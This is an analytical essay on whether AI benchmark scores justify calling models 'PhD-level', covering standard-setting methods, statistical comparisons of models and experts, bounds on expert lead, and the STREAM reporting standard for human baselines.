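A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels and found little gain from having more than 15 to 20 judges unless a test is very short. But the judges' errors in their simulation were centred on the true value, so more judges would average them out. Adding judges would not remove a mistake that most of them make.

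Brandon's 2004 review of the method concludes that judges rank questions by difficulty in roughly the right order but miss the actual values too often. Mathematicians are therefore believable when they say that FrontierMath is harder than MMLU, but much less so when they estimate what share of FrontierMath a colleague would solve.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Examination bodies know about these problems and give judges chances to revise their estimates. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the United Kingdom used to set the pass marks for their membership examination. Examiners first made their estimates without the correct answers marked on the paper. For each question, the examiners with the highest and lowest estimates explained their reasons, and everyone could then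 revise. If the question had appeared in an earlier examination, the examiners also learned how many barely passing candidates had got it right, and could revise again.

The colleges had used past results to decide in advance that 30% to 40% of candidates should pass Part 1 and about 58% to 70% should pass Part 2. In 9 of 24 sittings of Part 2, the method's recommended pass mark would have put the pass rate outside these limits, so the colleges used the nearest permitted rate instead. They have since stopped relying on judges for routine pass marks and now calculate them from candidates' performance on questions shared by several examinations. Part 1 results have become a better predictor of Part 2 results.

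The defence of "PhD-level" is slightly wrong about medicine. Medical examinations rely heavily on experts' judgement, but thousands of candidates also sit them, and their scores are used to correct that judgement.

The benchmarks also skip most of the expert judgment used to set a passing score. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie advise examination bodies to write down what someone at each level should be able to do, train 10 to 15 judges, document each step, and check after the first use whether the results make sense. None of the main benchmarks defines a barely competent PhD holder or has judges estimate how many such people would answer each question correctly. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam rated the questions with the answers in front of them, and FrontierMath's reviewers rated difficulty. MMLU came closest, using examination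 percentiles and educated guesses, but it estimated how top candidates would score on whole subjects.

No one has set the score at which a model reaches expert level on Humanity's Last Exam. It could be 30% or 80%. Setting it wouldn't take much expert time compared with building a benchmark. By Zieky and Perie's figures, a panel for one test in one subject takes 13 judges two days, or about 200 hours in total. SciPredict took 7,380 hours to build, though it covers 33 subfields and would need several panels.

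The label "PhD-level" could also be defended as a description of what people with PhDs ought to know, rather than a prediction of what they would score. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) argue in *Angoff anchor statements* that examiners in general should think this way, asking what it is important for every candidate to achieve rather than how difficult it is. If the label is read this way, evidence that judges are bad at predicting scores would matter much less.

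It is reasonable to expect every expert to know the answers in a medical examination, because every doctor should recognise a heart attack. But this works badly for the benchmarks, because they include questions that most experts don't need to be able to answer. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has a question about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. It is there because a specialist knew the answer and AI models didn't, not because every biologist ought to know it.

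### Claims about other models and about the questions

A benchmark score can support some claims without any of this. The easiest is that one model is better than another at a particular test. Human scores are irrelevant here, but the claim does assume that both models had the same questions and conditions, that neither had seen the answers, and that the makers hadn't used only one of them to filter the questions. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. If *b* is the number of questions that only model A got right and *c* the number that only model B got right, a simple check is

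*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Suppose model A answers 1,370 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly and model B answers 1,300. If only A is right on 285 questions and only B is right on 215, *z* is 3.1, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. On the 41 private problems of FrontierMath's Tier 4, a model that solves 40 isn't clearly better than one that solves 38. Even if their results differ on only two problems, there would be a 50% chance of one model solving both if the two were equally good.

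Showing that the questions need PhD training requires human scores. A question writer's doctorate shows only that someone with a doctorate knew the answer. The claim holds only if people with the training usually succeed and capable people without it usually fail, so both groups have to be tested. GPQA reports scores for both, 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts.

This evidence can require fairly few answers. If one expert and one non-expert had each answered 100 of GPQA's questions, the gap of 31 points would have had a standard error of about 7 points, assuming independent answers. That would have been enough to show that training helps, but it would have shown little about how the experts compare with any particular model.

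### Claims that a model is below experts

A score of 5% or 25% on a test that experts wrote shows that a model is below expert level only if experts would score higher on the same questions. People often conclude from such scores that a model is well below expert level, as the FrontierMath announcement and the Humanity's Last Exam paper did. But experts' scores can also be low. People with advanced degrees got about 20% on SciPredict, and virologists' average on questions picked for them is usually quoted as about 22%. A model that scores 25% might therefore be behind the experts on one test and ahead of them on another.

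One could argue that experts as a group would score 100%, because each question's author answered it, and that any model scoring lower is behind them.

That is correct as a statement about the pooled score, but the pooled score can be very far from what any expert would get. Imagine a department of 100 specialists, each of whom writes one question about their own thesis and can answer 20% of their colleagues' questions. Each specialist's expected score is

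(1 + 0.2 × 99) / 100 = 20.8%,

and the department's pooled score is 100%. A model with 45% scores more than twice as much as any of them could expect, yet it is 55 points behind "experts as a group".

The people who write a benchmark's questions have an advantage because they choose questions they have already answered, sometimes after months of work. If we credit people with every question that any one of them has solved, we should do the same for AI models. By October 2025, AI models had between them solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems of the time. A model could also write a test from questions it had already answered correctly and score 100%, but that would not show that it was better than people.

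Not every author solved their own question correctly. If the answer key is wrong, the author either got the question wrong or wrote down the wrong answer. Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath's problems, though some of these may have had a correct answer and a badly worded question.

If a model fails a question whose reference answer is correct, at least one person, the question's author, can do something the model couldn't do on that attempt. A laboratory with exactly that problem should ask the author. But the model could still be more useful than nearly everyone else the laboratory could have asked.

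Showing that a model is below experts in the ordinary sense requires giving the questions to specialists who didn't write them and finding that they outscore the model by more than the margin of error.

### Claims that a model matches a PhD in the field

"It matches a PhD in the field" is a more demanding claim than "it isn't clearly worse". Suppose experts' scores on a chemistry test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If *n* of them take the test, the 95% interval for their mean extends about

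1.96 × 20 / √*n*

points in each direction. With ten experts, that is 12 points. If their mean is 60%, a model that scores 50% and a model that scores 70% are both statistically level with them, although one of these models is much better than the other. To pin the mean down to within 5 points takes about 62 experts, in chemistry alone.

A comparison with PhDs has to use experts in the field being tested and treat each field separately, because an average can hide large differences, such as the one between o1's physics and chemistry scores. The questions also need to be a reasonable sample of what people in the field know. A set filtered against models can't be such a sample, because the filter removes questions the models can already answer.

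Someone could instead use standard setting, in which a panel of chemists defines what a new PhD holder knows and estimates a pass mark. A model that scored above the mark would have passed a PhD-level test in much the same sense that people pass exams, and the label would be defensible. The pass mark would still depend on how well the chemists could predict scores on hard questions, so even a small trial in which chemists took the test would make the label much more convincing.

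### Claims that a model can do a PhD's work

A score shows that a model can do the work of someone with a PhD only if performance on the test predicts performance at work. In people, it often does to some extent. A graduate student who can solve difficult problems in spectroscopy has usually also learned to prepare a sample, notice when an instrument is drifting and decide when an experiment isn't worth finishing, because the same training taught all of these skills. A model can learn to solve the problems without learning the rest, so we can't assume that the correlation found in people holds for models.

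Even for people, medical examiners don't assume that a high written score shows clinical skill. The physicians' membership examination has two written parts, and candidates who pass both still have to take a third, in which they examine real patients and talk to actors playing patients. If a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a medical graduate can examine a patient, it is hard to see why it would show that a language model can.

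The most direct evidence would come from giving models and PhD holders the same long tasks from real research, with similar resources, and having judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. *TasteVal* does part of this for AI research. Researchers could also measure many models on both a benchmark and real work, to see whether benchmark scores predict success at the work. Examination bodies could do better at this too. McManus and colleagues write that hardly any studies seriously check standards against real data, and they think the best test of a standard is probably how well it predicts later performance.

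### What follows without a human baseline

Even if no expert has taken a test, the model's score limits how far ahead experts could be. Let *m* be the model's score and *e* the key error rate. As on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert who always gives the right answer would score about 1 − *e*, assuming they never match a wrong key. The experts' lead over the model is therefore at most about

1 − *e* − *m*.

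If we don't want to assume anything about the key, the limit is 1 − *m*, because nobody can score more than 100%.

The table applies this to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath and to the best model's roughly 61% on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions. The error rates for the answer keys are assumptions. The 2.4% for Tier 4 is equivalent to one wrong answer in the key to the 41 private problems. The 15.4% and 29% for biology are taken from the checks of Humanity's Last Exam.

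| Model's score | Assumed key error rate | Perfect expert's score | Experts' lead is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 0% | 100% | 2.4 points |
| 97.6% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0 points |
| 61% | 0% | 100% | 39 points |
| 61% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 23.6 points |
| 61% | 29% | 71% | 10 points |

Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems, so no group of mathematicians, however good and however long they had, could beat it on these problems by more than one problem, or 2.4 points. If two of the benchmark's 41 reference answers were wrong, at least one of the 40 answers marked correct would actually be wrong, and Astra would have outscored a mathematician who made no mistakes, who would get 39.

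When a model scores 61%, the limit on the experts' possible lead is almost useless for deciding who is ahead. Experts could lead by up to 39 points, or up to 10 if we assume a very bad answer key. In this case, the institute had tested experts, who scored 38%, 23 points below the model. We could not have worked that out from the model's score alone.

The limit also applies only to how far ahead experts could be. We know that they can't be far ahead of Astra on Tier 4, but not whether they would be five points behind it or ninety. The limit is informative only when a model scores close to the maximum, and by then the benchmark is saturated and no longer much use for comparing models.

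### What the STREAM standard asks for

If a company compares its model with people, readers need enough detail to judge the comparison. STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, sets a minimum level and a higher "full credit" level for each item a company should report.

| | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Number of people, their fields and qualifications | How the company recruited them |
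| How they scored | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Margin of error, why this summary was chosen, and how the human test differed from the model's |
| Under what conditions | Time allowed and tools available | How the company motivated people, and how long they actually spent per question |

A company's own report has to include the details of how the human experts were tested, even if someone else tested them. The company couldn't print only "human experts: 65%" beside its model's GPQA score and leave readers to find the rest.

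OpenAI's post about o1 would not meet STREAM's minimum, because it omits how many PhD holders the company recruited and how long they had. The post is older than STREAM and wasn't a report on dangerous capabilities, so OpenAI broke no rule, but readers would still need those details to judge the comparison with PhDs.

An invented example in STREAM shows why the margin of error matters. Fifteen experts score a mean of 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be above the mean but inside the interval, so its developer couldn't confidently say that it had beaten experts of this kind.

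A company without a human baseline has to explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be that testing people is infeasible or uninformative. Cost, law or safety may make it infeasible, for instance if the task would involve making a banned substance. It may be uninformative because the tasks are trivial for people or weaker models have already scored far above experts. For full credit, the company should support its reason, for example with a rough estimate of the cost.

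The company also has to offer another way to interpret the score. If its model isn't among the most capable, the company can compare it with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons like this could hide a dangerous absolute level, since each new model might look acceptable beside the last. The company can also ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, eight biosecurity specialists agree over three rounds that 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning.

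This is close to standard setting, so the research on judges' predictions is a reason to be cautious about the exact thresholds. But where to start taking precautions depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and a panel can decide that without predicting anyone's score.

STREAM covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company could test three badly chosen experts and still get full credit for describing them fully, but readers would be able to see how few experts it tested.

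### Whether expert baselines cost too much

One can reasonably argue against requiring expert baselines at all. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and that few people can write such questions. They assume that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They also expect private benchmark makers to spend too little, because a maker who receives only part of the benefit stops investing while further spending would still benefit society by more than it costs.

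Their argument is about writing questions, but the people who can write the hardest tests are largely the same people who could sit them. If every benchmark needed a second group of these experts, there might be fewer hard benchmarks. Testing them can take a lot of money or time, as with *TasteVal*'s $9,123 per human attempt or the years of mathematicians' time that Tier 4 would take.

Expert scores are also unstable, as the different results on GPQA Diamond show. A baseline from people who couldn't use AI may soon be a poor measure of specialists who use it every day. Publishing a doubtful number can also do more harm than publishing none, as happened with MMLU's 89.8% once companies stopped calling it an estimate.

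The argument from cost seems right for Tier 4 and other tests whose questions each take weeks, but it is much weaker for tests with short questions. A baseline doesn't have to cover the whole test, and specialists' fees for a random sample of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam might come to about $40,000. Benton's results suggest that even a handful of test takers can be more informative than a panel of judges. His evidence is from school mathematics and concerns which questions are harder, not the average score, so relying on five specialists for a close comparison would be rash, but five would probably be enough to tell an expert score of 30% from one of 80%.

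If experts' scores vary so much with time, tools and specialty, "expert-level" means very little until someone describes the experts and the conditions under which they were tested. This variation is a reason to publish that description with the experts' score, as McCaslin and colleagues ask, and to avoid the label when there is neither.

A maker who can't afford to test experts can call the questions expert-written, which is true and adds no expense. The benchmark will still rank models and show how quickly they improve. It needs a human baseline only if someone wants to compare the models with people, and the companies that most often make this comparison can afford one. For others who want to make it, Esposito and Zhang's argument about private makers is a good case for public funding, and the UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can recruit the experts and publish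 their scores.
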